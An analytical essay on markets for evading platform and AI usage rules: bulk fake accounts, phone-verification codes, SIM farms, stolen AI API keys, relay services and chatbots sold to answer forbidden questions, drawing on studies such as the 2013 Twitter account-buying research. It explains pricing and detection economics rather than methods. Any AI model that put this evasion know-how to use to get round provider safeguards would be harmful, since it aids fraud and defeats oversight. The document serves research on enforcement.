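# Paid evasion of AI usage policies and what the history of social media enforcement predicts

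## How markets for breaking platform rules work

In an evasion market, people buy and sell goods or services for getting around the rules of an online platform or an AI provider. On social media the trade is about fifteen years old. People buy fake accounts, followers, hijacked logins and the codes that platforms text to new users, and the platforms have responded with mass suspensions, phone checks, lawsuits and pressure on the sellers' banks. Since 2023 similar sellers have offered chatbots that answer forbidden questions, stolen access to paid AI services, and resold access to models that their customers could not otherwise use. It is uncertain how well the social media record predicts what will happen to the AI trade. The goods are similar, but the buyers often differ, and many of the figures for both trades come from advertisements.

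### What the rules forbid and what sellers offer

Social media rules on accounts mostly concern who is behind an account and whether its activity is genuine. They typically ban mass registration, buying popularity and using somebody else's login. An AI provider's usage policy, which sets out who may use the service and for what, has similar rules and a long list of forbidden purposes. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, prohibits weapons development, malware and fraud, among other things. A separate part protects the service itself by forbidding customers to open a new account after a ban, pay with stolen cards, supply Claude to people in countries that Anthropic does not serve, or resell it without permission. It also forbids jailbreaking, which means writing an input that makes the model produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. OpenAI's *Usage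 policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, also forbid circumventing safeguards, and now require any intermediary platform to get the company's approval before giving third parties direct access to its models.

A customer who breaks these rules usually risks little more than losing the account, unless the breach is also a crime, such as paying with a stolen card. Companies also relax some limits for approved users. Anthropic lets security and life-science users apply for adjusted safeguards, and OpenAI grants exceptions to particular partners. The evasion market serves people who would be turned down, would rather not apply, or want the service for less money.

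Much of what buyers pay for is access. On social media that means an account, either newly registered in bulk or stolen from its owner (account takeover). A phone-verified account, registered using a code sent to a phone number, costs more. Some sellers add a replacement guarantee, promising a new account if the platform bans the old one. AI sellers also deal in API keys, secret strings that let software use an AI service and bill the key's owner. Thieves can collect keys with an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords, login sessions and keys from an infected computer. In stolen-key resale, the AI provider bills the victim for the buyer's use; security firms call the theft LLMjacking or token jacking. A relay service (also "transfer station" or "shadow API") keeps control of the accounts and forwards its customers' requests to the AI provider.

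Other sellers offer forbidden output, through either a jailbreak or a ready-made chatbot that does not refuse. Such a chatbot is often a wrapper, a product that puts its own name and interface on somebody else's AI model. That model may be a commercial one or an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Social media has no close equivalent, but the nearest is the sale of followers and likes, where the buyer pays for a result and never handles the accounts that produce it.

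Both trades rely on suppliers who sell phone numbers, solutions to CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs), proxies that hide where a connection comes from, and payment cards. Many of the numbers come from SIM farms, equipment that holds many SIM cards and receives verification codes in bulk. Suppliers can easily reuse these inputs across platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), one SIM card can serve hundreds of sites, and vendors recover its cost on codes for popular apps before profiting from the rest. An AI company that introduces a phone check today therefore faces sellers who already have the numbers. An identity check, also called know-your-customer or KYC, requires more than a number, for example a photo ID and a live selfie.

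### Why the sellers specialise

In *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (2015), Thomas, Huang and colleagues explained why one criminal rarely does all of this alone. Drawing on a decade of research, they divided internet crime into profit centres and support centres. Profit centres bring in money from outside the underground, for example by selling counterfeit goods or emptying bank accounts, while support centres sell inputs to other criminals.

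Their example is a spammer who wants to sell replica handbags on Twitter. The spammer buys fake accounts from a merchant, who has paid separately for the proxies, CAPTCHA solvers and text-message verification on foreign SIM cards needed to make them. Other contractors supply the web address and hosting for the site that the spammer's links lead to. When a Twitter user buys a handbag there, an affiliate programme, a business that runs the shop and pays outsiders to bring in customers, takes the card payment and arranges delivery. The spammer collects a commission, commonly 30–50% of the sale in this line of business.

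Splitting up the work saves money. CAPTCHA services hire people in low-wage countries, where even some of the busiest workers earn under $50 a month. A spammer with one small campaign could hardly organise such hiring. Splitting the work also spreads risk, because the affiliate programme pays only for sales, and an affiliate who hasn't bought stock can leave a failing programme at once. Outsourcing makes it easier for would-be criminals to start, as *Plug and Prey?* points out, because a newcomer needs money more than skill. *Crime is boring* describes much of the labour of maintaining the shared infrastructure as tedious work by low-skilled people.

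Thomas and colleagues gathered prices from earlier studies and from their own enquiries:

| Good | Estimated price |
|---|---|
| 1,000 solved CAPTCHAs | $1–2 |
| 1,000 text-message verifications | $200 |
| 1,000 SIM cards | $140–420 |
| 150 proxy addresses for a month | $25 |
| 1,000 Twitter accounts | $1–20 |
| 1,000 Hotmail accounts | $4–30 |
| 1,000 phone-verified Facebook accounts | $80–400 |
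| 1,000 phone-verified Google accounts | $80–500 |

Phone verification explains much of the price gap between cheap and expensive accounts. On this view, a technical barrier works by raising rule-breakers' costs. Support centres depend on money that a profit centre must eventually bring in, so a platform that makes one input expensive enough can make schemes unprofitable without ever detecting them. The research left open how far criminals bought such inputs instead of making their own.

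The framework fits some AI buyers better than others. A fraudster who rents an unrestricted chatbot to write phishing messages is an ordinary customer of a support centre. The framework fits less well when a programmer in a country Anthropic does not serve pays a relay service for help with ordinary code, because the programmer is spending their own money and the purchase has no victim. Thomas and colleagues assumed that support centres have no credible non-criminal use, which looks wrong for relay services. Fighting fraud would not reduce demand from buyers like this programmer.

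### What a working day costs

Thomas and colleagues describe a contest in which websites try to raise the price of a fake account and to shorten the time it stays useful. One line of arithmetic puts the two together:

cost per working day = price of an account ÷ expected days before suspension

A hypothetical account that costs $10 and lasts 20 days on average costs its user $0.50 a day. If the platform learns to find such accounts in 5 days, the cost rises to $2 a day. If detection stays the same but a new phone check raises the price to $40, the cost is also $2 a day. With both changes, it is $8 a day. If the platform bans a constant share of the surviving accounts each day, the daily cost equals the price times the daily ban rate. A 5% rate gives an average life of 20 days, and a 20% rate gives 5 days.

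The buyer stops when an account costs more per working day than it brings in after other expenses. Someone who clears $1.50 a day can afford the original account but has to quit if the cost rises to $2 a day. To break even, this buyer needs a $10 account to last about a week. Someone who clears $5 a day continues until both the price and the ban rate have gone up. This kind of enforcement drives out the least profitable abuse first, which may not be the most harmful.

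Fraud and replacement guarantees change what buyers actually pay. If half the sellers take the money and deliver nothing, a buyer pays twice the listed price, on average, for each working account. A replacement guarantee moves the cost of bans onto the seller. If a $10 sale carries a 30-day guarantee, each account lasts 5 days, and the seller can make one for $1, the seller supplies six accounts and keeps $4. If accounts last half as long, the seller needs twelve and loses $2 on the sale. The seller must then raise the price, shorten the guarantee or break it, and the buyer may notice nothing until that happens.

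Some buyers need an account for a single afternoon, so faster suspension helps only if it comes before they finish. This is difficult for AI providers because a person who wants one forbidden answer no longer needs the account once the answer arrives.

Enforcement can also raise the price of accounts by too little to end the trade. Thomas and Bursztein (2015) reported in *New research* that Google had made its accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market. The trade in those accounts continued. In the invented example, a price increase of that size has about the same effect as cutting an account's life from 20 days to 15, and it would stop only buyers for whom an account was barely worth buying.

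### Where the trade goes after enforcement

When one source becomes too expensive, a buyer may still find another worth paying for. Displacement is the movement of sellers or buyers to another seller, method, platform or product after enforcement. In seller displacement, customers of a closed shop buy the same product from another shop. In method displacement, sellers offer the same product but change how they make it, for instance by using physical SIM cards once a platform blocks internet phone numbers. In platform displacement, the business moves to a site with weaker checks. In product displacement, sellers switch to a different product, for instance from newly registered fake accounts to hijacked real ones.

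Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police, classifies displacement by time, place, target, tactic and offence. The guide uses a separate term, replacement, for when a new offender takes the place of one who has stopped. The two are easy to confuse online, because a shop that opens a week after a court closes another may belong to the same people or to a newcomer, and buyers are equally well supplied either way.

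To measure displacement, Guerette asks for figures from before and after the crackdown in three places: where the police acted, where the crime might move, and a similar place that neither the crackdown nor the displaced crime would affect. If crime falls by 100 offences in the target area and rises by 50 in the neighbouring one, the crackdown has still prevented 50. An online version would need prices, stock and account lifetimes from the platform that acted, its likeliest substitute, and a third, unaffected platform. An unaffected platform is hard to find when one SIM card serves hundreds of sites. Spotting a banned seller's name on a new forum is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how much of the seller's business moved too.

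Researchers disagree about how much displacement to expect. Thomas and colleagues, citing research on drugs, stolen goods and prostitution, argued that offenders adapt quickly and that nothing will wholly deter them. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a chapter of Guerette's guide, draws a different conclusion from evidence on street crime. A review of 102 evaluations looked for displacement 572 times and found it in 26% of those checks. In 27%, it found a fall in crime that the police had not targeted. The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, not the share of crime that moved. In a subset of 13 studies that allowed the comparison, the crime that moved tended to be less than the crime prevented.

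Those results probably understate how often online offenders move elsewhere. The Center reports that offenders who are after money move more readily than others, and that distance and unfamiliar methods discourage moving. Account sellers are after money, and they can easily reach another platform and use the same phone numbers there. Even so, the street studies are a good reason to measure whether sellers move before concluding that they do.

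### How far to trust the numbers

Most figures on evasion markets come from advertisements, which don't show whether anything sold. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) reviewed the leading studies of chat channels where thieves offered stolen card numbers and found that none had confirmed a completed sale. The security company Symantec had nevertheless added up $163 million in asking prices for cards and put their potential worth at $5.3 billion, by assuming the median fraud loss of $350 on every card. Herley and Florêncio assumed that a quarter of the cards sold and that buyers doubled their money, which gave $82 million, and they thought even that was high. Security vendors sell protection against the threats they measure, so their totals deserve more suspicion than their raw observations. Platforms have an interest too, and the figure for more expensive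 Google accounts comes from Google's own researchers.

Many sellers also cheat. Herley and Florêncio compared the card channels to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good wares from bad. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, sellers will accept an item's quality in dollars, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At any price *p*, only items of quality *p* or less are offered. Their average quality is *p*/2, so buyers will pay only three quarters of *p*, and nobody trades. To estimate the share of cheats, Herley and Florêncio assumed that a genuine card selling for $3.50 yields $35 of fraud and that buyers require an average return of twice what they spend. Under those assumptions, 80% of the cards on offer are worthless.

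Trade continues despite this problem. Researchers who bought Twitter accounts in 2012 and 2013 mostly got what they paid for, but since 2023 some sellers of criminal chatbots have taken payment and delivered nothing. The lemons argument depends on anonymous sellers and buyers with no recourse, as in the chat channels of 2009. Repeat business, forum reviewers who vet new sellers, and replacement guarantees all weaken it. Only a test purchase can show how well these safeguards work for a given seller. When researchers at the University of Cambridge tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's codes worked 21% of the time and another's worked over 90% of the time. At equal prices and without refunds, a working account from the worse provider would cost more than four times as much. A test purchase shows quality only at the time it is made, and it doesn't measure how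 many other people are buying.

Price changes call for the same caution. The Cambridge team found that the price of verifying a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the 30 days before national elections, probably because demand rose. A platform that had tightened its checks that month could easily have mistaken the increase for a sign that the checks were working. Sales volumes would help distinguish the two explanations, since effective enforcement should reduce sales while higher demand should increase them. But researchers see sellers' records mainly when criminals leak them or police seize them.

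## Fake Twitter accounts sold in bulk, 2012–2013

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months and used Twitter's logs to see how the sellers had made them. They then found several million more accounts made the same way. Twitter suspended nearly all of these at once, and the researchers kept buying accounts to see how the suspensions affected the trade.

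### Buying from 27 sellers

The team, drawn from two universities, a research institute and Twitter, found sellers through search engines, hacker forums and freelance-job sites. Ten sellers ran their own web shops, five advertised on forums and twelve worked through freelance sites. After a test purchase, the researchers ordered every two weeks where they could, usually 1,000 accounts at a time, from June 2012 to April 2013. Sellers filled 140 of 144 orders. Counting replacements for duplicates, the team received 121,027 accounts for about $5,000.

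Twitter had given permission on strict terms. The researchers never logged in to the accounts or posted from them, and they looked at personal data only on Twitter's premises. They also left the passwords unchanged, so any later activity had to come from somebody else. Somebody logged in to 10% of the accounts after the sale, and 6% started tweeting or following people, which the team took to mean that the seller had resold them. Eight sellers also tried to pass off duplicates, and one offered the same 1,000 accounts three times.

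Cheating varied widely among sellers. Four resold at least 97% of the accounts they had delivered, while the five who supplied the most accounts resold 4% or less. The prospect of repeat business may have discouraged the larger sellers from cheating, but the researchers also chose which sellers to buy from again partly by the quality of their accounts, which would produce the same pattern.

### Prices and what went into them

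Accounts cost between one and 20 cents each, or $10–200 per thousand, with a median of four cents. Individual sellers' prices stayed roughly level over the ten months, and none rose by more than three cents an account. Sellers delivered 70% of orders within a day. The researchers took the steady prices and quick delivery as signs that Twitter was putting little pressure on the trade. Thomas and colleagues' 2015 survey of underground prices lists $1–20 per thousand, but this is probably an error, because the 2013 study gives the same range per hundred.

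Sellers relied on other people's goods and services for much of the work. The RCMP, Canada's federal police, gives prices for email and internet addresses in *Fake users reap real gains*, its article about the study. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues had earlier studied the market for solved CAPTCHA puzzles in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010).

| Input | Price per 1,000 | Use in the purchased accounts |
|---|---|---|
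| Email accounts | $4–6 | Sellers confirmed 77% of accounts by email, mostly through Hotmail |
| Infected computers to register from | $6–10 | 79% of accounts came from unique internet addresses |
| Solved CAPTCHAs | from $1 | Sellers solved one for 35% of accounts |

If every account needed one of each input, the inputs for 1,000 accounts would have cost roughly $11–17, against a typical selling price of $40. The difference had to cover software, labour and profit. This is a rough sum from advertised prices, and a seller who reused internet addresses would have spent less.

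Twitter asked for a CAPTCHA only when several registrations came from one address. Sellers failed 92% of their attempts at these CAPTCHAs, but a failed attempt cost almost nothing. At an 8% success rate, a seller needs only 12 or 13 tries per account on average. Chris Grier, one of the researchers, said in MIT Technology Review's *Buying 120,000 Twitter Accounts Reveals New Way to Block Spam* (2013) that CAPTCHAs did not seem to have affected the cost of accounts at all.

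The high failure rate suggests that most sellers used software, which is a little surprising because Motoyama and colleagues had found that hiring people to solve the puzzles usually made more sense. Human solvers got 75–90% of one popular type right. They calculated that a program that costs $10,000 to write must solve 20 million puzzles before it becomes cheaper than workers paid 50 cents per thousand, and websites tend to change the puzzle before then. The Twitter sellers had an even lower success rate than the 18–30% usual for software, and Thomas and colleagues could not explain why.

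Accounts with a confirmed email address cost the researchers $47 per thousand on average, and accounts without one cost $30. The $17 difference is about three or four times the price of the email accounts, so it probably also includes the work of answering the confirmation messages, and may partly reflect differences between sellers. The RCMP article puts the premium at only 20%, which is close to the cost of the email account alone. Fewer than half of the purchased accounts came with the password to their email address, so Twitter could have locked out many buyers by asking them to confirm the address again. Twitter did not require a phone number, a check that raised prices far more on Facebook and Google.

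Sellers also advertised "pre-aged" accounts, registered months before the sale. Platforms want stronger evidence before suspending older accounts because these are more likely to belong to real people. The median account in the study was 31 days old at purchase, though one seller's accounts were typically 323 days old. Yet the researchers told Krebs on Security (2013), a security news site, that they found little connection between an account's age and how long it survived.

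Older accounts still cost more. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), a security company's survey of account shops, found one shop charging $9 for a new account on X (formerly Twitter) and $20 for an old one. Another shop sold ChatGPT and Gemini accounts alongside X accounts. The $9 and $20 prices are for single accounts, so they don't show how much the bulk price has changed since 2013. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) found a median price of $157, but this doesn't show the change either, because accounts on the marketplaces it studied often come with an existing audience.

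### How many addresses a seller controlled

A website can block an internet address that registers too many accounts, so large sellers needed a great many addresses. To estimate how many, the researchers borrowed a method that biologists use to count fish. They took a batch of accounts that one seller had registered within 24 hours and split it into an earlier and a later half. If the earlier half used *m* addresses, the later half used *c*, and *r* addresses appeared in both, the estimated total is:

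N = (m + 1)(c + 1) ÷ (r + 1) − 1

A small overlap implies a large pool. If each half used 500 addresses and 24 appeared in both, the estimate would be about 10,000. The estimate for the biggest seller in the study was about 22,000 addresses on a single day, with a margin of error of nearly 5,000. For the tenth biggest, it was about 4,400. The researchers believed that the addresses belonged to hacked computers that the sellers controlled or rented. The registrations came from 164 countries. Damon McCoy, another of the researchers, told Krebs on Security that the most common countries were those where access to infected machines was cheap.

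### Turning the purchases into a detector

Twitter's existing defences mostly caught accounts only after they misbehaved. Twitter suspended just 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed idle, but it acted quickly once spamming began. In the doctoral dissertation *The Role of the Underground Economy in Social Network Spam and Abuse*, Thomas (2013) found that Twitter had caught 77% of an earlier sample of suspended spam accounts within a day of their first tweet. But accounts cost four cents each, so even those that lasted only a day were cheap to replace. To disrupt the trade more, Twitter had to catch accounts before anyone used them.

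The sellers registered accounts with software, which left regularities in the account details. For each seller, the researchers grouped the purchased accounts by how their names, usernames and email addresses were built. In an invented example, the username AnnaBell7 for "Anna Bell" has the same structure as RuthCole4 for "Ruth Cole". The researchers ignored groups of fewer than ten accounts and turned the others into search patterns.

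Plenty of real people choose usernames like these, so a matching name was not enough. The account also had to resemble the seller's other accounts in three respects:

- what it did during and just after registration (new users often import contacts or open the tutorial, and the sellers' programs skipped many such steps)
- the browser details it sent
- how long it took to fill in the form, which for one small seller was a second at most

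The team didn't use the country or hour of registration, because sellers had scattered both too widely.

The researchers estimated precision, the share of flagged accounts that really are fake, at 99.99% by checking by hand a random sample of 200 accounts flagged by each seller's patterns. They estimated coverage at 95% by counting how many of their purchased accounts the detector recognised. The coverage figure is less reliable because the researchers had built the patterns from those same accounts, and it applies only to these 27 sellers.

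Some sellers changed their methods so rarely that two purchases were enough to recognise their accounts for the rest of the study. Several others changed at the same time, around October and January. The researchers suspected that these sellers used the same registration software or bought accounts from one another. One freelancer's accounts matched the patterns of nine other sellers. There were probably fewer producers than sellers, which would help a platform because one good pattern could identify accounts from several sellers.

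### How much spam the sellers supplied

The researchers ran the detector over a year of Twitter registrations and found several million matches; Twitter kept the exact number secret. In typical active months, the 27 sellers registered 10–20% of all the accounts that Twitter later suspended for spam, and at the peak they registered 60%. These figures cover only the spam accounts that Twitter caught, and the sellers' share of the ones it missed could be higher or lower.

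The team estimated revenue by counting an account as sold once it had tweeted or formed a connection, then multiplying the number sold by the lowest and highest prices each seller had charged. This gave a total of $127,000–459,000. The method is much better than adding up advertisements because it counts accounts that somebody was using, though it leaves out any that buyers had not yet started using. The paper gives the total for a year, while Thomas gives it for ten months. Both describe 73% of the detected accounts as sold and 37% as unsold, which adds up to 110%.

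Even the highest estimate averages only $17,000 per seller, although many sellers also sold accounts for other websites. Spam and fake antivirus businesses took in tens of millions of dollars. Bulk accounts were cheap for those businesses, so spammers could have absorbed a large price increase without much harm.

### The mass suspension and the two weeks after it

Twitter's staff and the researchers adjusted the detector and applied it to every account registered since March 2012. Twitter first suspended flagged accounts in batches of ten thousand and then a hundred thousand, watching how many users complained, before suspending the rest. The suspensions covered accounts still in the sellers' stock and accounts that spammers had bought but not yet used. Thomas and colleagues estimated that they removed 95% of the accounts the 27 sellers had registered.

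Only 0.08% of the suspended accounts asked for reinstatement, and Twitter judged 93% of those requests fraudulent. That leaves about six apparent mistakes per 100,000 suspensions. The true number may be higher, since people who had stopped using Twitter would not have noticed the suspension.

The researchers immediately placed 16 orders with the ten sellers they thought had the most stock. Of the 14,067 accounts they received, 90% were already suspended. When they asked for replacements, one seller answered, "All of the stock got suspended ... Not just mine". A large web shop put up a notice in Russian that it had temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Two weeks later the researchers bought another 6,879 accounts, and 54% were suspended on arrival.

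The purge barely moved list prices and did not slow delivery, but it raised the price of a working account about tenfold. At four cents each, with 90% dead and no replacements, a working account costs 40 cents. Within two weeks the share of dead accounts fell to 54%, which brought that price down to just under nine cents. Neither change was visible in the sellers' advertisements. The researchers published no later purchases, so it is unknown whether the price returned all the way to four cents.

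There are two explanations for how the sellers recovered. Vern Paxson, one of the researchers, told Krebs on Security that once sellers catch on, they change small details and the patterns stop matching. The simpler explanation, given in the RCMP article, is that Twitter had run the sweep only once, so sellers could keep registering accounts through the same gaps. In the 2015 survey, Thomas and colleagues also wrote that Twitter had made no changes to stop new fake registrations. The researchers did not report how many of the working accounts still fitted the old patterns, which would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

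A single purge works only until sellers restock, which took days or weeks in this case. If Twitter had checked every new registration against the patterns used in the purge, sellers would at least have had to change their software before restocking.

### Detection at registration

Grier told MIT Technology Review that Twitter wanted to build the detector into its sign-up process, and the researchers were helping. But they had designed it for old registrations, whose makers could no longer react to it. Guofei Gu, a spam researcher at Texas A&M University who was not involved, expected spammers to learn the new rules and get around them.

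Facebook's experience suggests that screening accounts at registration helps less than one might hope. Facebook was doing this by 2019, but according to *Friend or Faux* (2020), a study using Facebook's data, fake accounts that got through and made connections still made up about 5% of monthly active users. That figure doesn't include the accounts the screening stopped, so we can't tell from it whether the screening was worthwhile.

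A platform has to keep buying accounts from the sellers to keep such a detector current. The expense is small, about $5,000 for the whole Twitter study. Paxson said the difficulty was the amount of work, and MIT Technology Review noted that anti-spam teams were not used to working this way. McCoy told SC Magazine that many of the sellers were still in business.

Gu suggested identifying the spammers' tricks that would cost the most to replace and targeting those. A new naming pattern cost a seller almost nothing, and a thousand new internet addresses cost less than $10. Phone numbers cost more, at 10 to 25 cents per verification, which was several times the price of a finished Twitter account. Thomas and colleagues recommended asking for a phone number when an account looked suspicious but the evidence was too weak to suspend it.

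## Phone verification and the trade in text-message codes, 2013–2026

Platforms ask new users for a phone number partly to confirm that they are people and partly to make accounts expensive. By 2013 the older checks no longer made accounts expensive. Paying people to solve a thousand CAPTCHAs cost 70 cents, a thousand email accounts cost $5–8, and a pool of 15,000–30,000 IP addresses cost $250 a month. Phone numbers are harder to get in bulk because somebody normally has to buy a SIM card, and phone-verified accounts sold for 10 to 100 times as much as accounts without a number. These figures come from *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, a study of Google accounts by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, several of whom had earlier bought fake Twitter accounts for research.

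### Google's carrier penalties, 2013–2014

The researchers tracked the prices that 14 sellers advertised and bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts, the last 2,478 of them in April 2014. Google also gave them a random sample of 300,000 phone-verified accounts that it had disabled for abuse. In the first round of purchases, seven sellers charged $85–500 per thousand accounts. They delivered within two days, and every account worked.

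Google disabled 68% of those accounts within a month. If it disabled a constant share each day, the average account lasted about 26 days, so one bought for 8.5 cents cost about a third of a cent per day. Phone verification had made Google accounts much more expensive than Twitter accounts, but they were still cheap.

One reason was that many sellers weren't paying for phone numbers. Some companies give away numbers that work over the internet without a SIM card, and sellers had used them to verify 24% of the accounts in the sample. By chaining several free services, sellers could get 25 accounts from one solved CAPTCHA. Google later closed this route, but between October and January it accounted for 60–80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled.

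Most of the other numbers came from ordinary mobile operators, many in India and Indonesia. The researchers suspected that people there were receiving codes for a living, in the same places where others solved CAPTCHAs. SIM cards cost 14–42 cents each in bulk.

While the free numbers lasted, advertised prices for Google accounts fell by 30–40%. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014) calls the drop market-wide in its abstract. But prices above $150 per thousand accounts stayed the same, so the cheaper sellers seem to have made most of the cuts.

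In January 2014 Google blocked internet phone numbers that people could get just by solving a CAPTCHA. It limited other known internet numbers, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian operators, to verifying one account each. Google could not block those operators outright because 91–99% of the accounts on the most abused ones were legitimate. If 98% of an operator's accounts are legitimate, blocking it turns away 49 legitimate users for every fake one. At Bandwidth.com, the American carrier behind most of the abused internet numbers, only 41% of accounts were legitimate.

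Prices then returned to their level before the free numbers. When the researchers bought accounts again in April, Bandwidth.com numbers had verified 12% of them, down from 80%. Some sellers had found internet phone services new to the researchers, and sellers were reusing numbers as many times as Google allowed. This is method displacement, and the higher prices suggest that the new methods cost more.

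The evidence is a correlation, with no unaffected market for comparison, and it shows only that the price recovered. Thomas and Bursztein's 2015 statement that Google had made its accounts 30–40% more expensive may refer to the same episode. If so, Google had only restored the old price.

Thomas and colleagues recommended that platforms watch black-market prices for early warning that a defence is failing. This worked for Google but would have been of little use to Twitter, since sellers' list prices hardly changed even when 90% of the accounts they delivered did not work. A likely explanation is that Twitter removed accounts that were cheap to replace, while Google raised the cost of making new ones.

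### When several accounts share a number

Fewer than 30% of the phone numbers in the Google study were unique to one account. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, used the study's prices to calculate how much sellers save by sharing. Suppose a number costs *K* and verifies *m* accounts, and each account needs a further *c* for an email address and a solved CAPTCHA. Then:

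cost per account = K ÷ m + c

This calculation uses 0.57 cents for *c*, the cost of an account without its phone number, and five for *m*, the number of accounts per phone number. Five was chosen because numbers used for at least five accounts were behind 58% of the abusive accounts. A seller who buys a separate 14-cent code for every account pays 14.57 cents per account. A seller who uses one SIM card for five accounts pays about 3.4 cents per account if the card costs 14 cents, and about 9 cents if it costs 42 cents. A platform that assumes one number per account would therefore overestimate the costs of a seller who reuses SIM cards this way by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

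The cheapest accounts in the Google study sold for 8.5 cents, less than the price of a single code. Either sharing or free internet numbers would explain that, and Maleki and colleagues don't claim to know which did.

The calculation favours limiting accounts per number over raising the price of numbers. With 42-cent SIM cards, a limit of three makes each account's share of the card 14 cents, the same as a separate code, so sharing a card no longer saves money. The cost of 60 accounts rises from $5.38 to $8.74, while a person who wants one account pays nothing extra. If codes became a cent more expensive instead, a person buying one code would pay the extra cent, while a seller using shared SIM cards would pay nothing extra. Cheaper cards need a stricter limit, which at 14 cents a card would be one account per number. The model doesn't account for the hardship this would cause families with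 one phone.

The prices are more than ten years old, so the calculation is more useful as an argument about limits than as an estimate of today's costs. It also covers only one platform at a time, while sellers now spread the cost of a SIM card over hundreds of platforms.

### Selling only the code

Some sellers still offer finished accounts, but much of the trade is now in codes alone. The customer chooses a platform and a country, and the service lends a number for long enough to receive one text message. Trend Micro's *SMS PVA Services' Use of Infected Android Phones Reveals Flaws*, a security company's 2022 description of the business, notes that customers could not rent a number for longer or receive messages from apps outside the service's list. Customers commonly also paid for a proxy so that their internet address matched the number's country.

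This arrangement would weaken the method that caught the Twitter accounts. Twitter's detector recognised sellers by patterns in how their software registered accounts, but here thousands of unrelated customers fill in the forms themselves. The phone number is the main thing their accounts still have in common. Buyers also lose access to the number quickly, within an hour for the abusive accounts in the Google study, compared with a month for legitimate ones. A platform that asked for a second code a week later could lock out many buyers, along with some legitimate users who had changed their number.

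A limit on accounts per number does much less against a seller who uses each number on many platforms. In a hypothetical example, a SIM card costs $5 and the seller uses it once on each of 100 platforms, charging 10 cents a code and bringing in $10. If one platform bans the number, the seller loses 10 cents. Only a limit that many platforms enforced together would make the card much less profitable, and they would have to share data on phone numbers.

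Platforms can also refuse particular kinds of number. Virtual numbers, which communications companies sell to businesses by the thousand, are cheap but often carry data that identifies the provider, and many platforms now block them. A physical SIM card from an ordinary operator is much harder to tell from a normal customer's. The University of Cambridge researchers think this difference largely explains why one vendor's American Facebook codes failed so much more often than another's.

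The hardest numbers to block belong to real people. Trend Micro investigated a service that charged less than its numbers should have cost to maintain, and traced the numbers to Android phones infected with malware. The malware copied only the messages that customers had ordered, so the phones' owners were unlikely to notice. If police investigate an account registered this way, the number leads them to the owner of the phone. Other people take part willingly. One service that police later closed paid SIM card owners to receive codes, according to ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide* (2025).

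Some public websites also offer free numbers and let anybody read the incoming messages. *Your Code is 0000* (2023), a study of 17,141 such numbers and about 70 million messages, found one-time codes in nearly 80% of the messages. The sites were receiving millions of messages a year, up from thousands when last measured in 2018. Some of their operators had strong ties to sellers of phone-verified accounts. Google, Facebook, banks and governments were still sending codes to these numbers.

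The customers are a mixed group. One vendor told The Jerusalem Post in December 2025 that it was a legal company serving software testers, marketers and people protecting their personal data. Trend Micro found services advertising unlimited discounted taxi rides, which customers could get by repeatedly claiming a ride company's new-user bonus. It also found malware using the codes in attempts to buy goods on credit.

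### What a code costs

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index is the best source of current prices for codes. Its researchers identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the top ten. They calculate prices from four vendors at a time and keep others in reserve. According to the index's *Methodology*, a program collects each vendor's price and stock for every combination of platform and country, then averages the prices, giving more weight to plentiful codes. The public version opened in July 2024 with 546 platforms and 198 countries and regions.

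The researchers published a year of this data in the journal *Science* in December 2025. It covers July 2024 to July 2025.

| Country of the number | Average price of a code | Platform | Average price of a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
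| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| | | Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

Codes in the Google study cost 14–20 cents, so there is no sign here that twelve years of enforcement have made them much more expensive. The comparison is loose because the old figures don't cover the same platforms and countries.

WhatsApp and Telegram codes cost about ten times as much as codes for Meta or X. An American number, for example, cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, told The Jerusalem Post that messaging apps may vet new accounts more strictly and called X "quite lax". WhatsApp said it also screens users by technical and behavioural signals, which would make a code alone worth less to the buyer.

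Another possible explanation for the price rises before elections on WhatsApp and Telegram is that both apps show other users an account's phone number, which reveals its country. Somebody who wants to pass as a local voter therefore needs a local number. Across 61 national elections, the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in Russia can discuss American politics without most readers noticing where it was registered. This pattern is consistent with influence campaigns buying codes, but the data contains no information about buyers.

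These are advertised prices, and they are only as reliable as other advertisements. The stock figures may also count some codes more than once, because the researchers suspect that several vendors resell other vendors' numbers. Roozenbeek's team registered some accounts to check that the codes worked, which most price surveys don't do.

The index tracks codes for OpenAI accounts, but the published results include no prices for those codes or for any other AI service's. Since the same SIM card can receive codes for hundreds of platforms, there is no obvious reason for an AI company's codes to cost much more than a social network's, unless the company refuses cheap virtual numbers. A code also doesn't get a buyer past the photo ID and selfie checks that some AI providers have added.

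### SIM card rules and national bans

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID requirements for buying them. A Japanese code costs almost 50 times as much as a British one, a far bigger difference than any platform has achieved through its own enforcement. But this compares different countries rather than the same country before and after a change, and it can't separate the effect of SIM card prices from that of the ID requirements.

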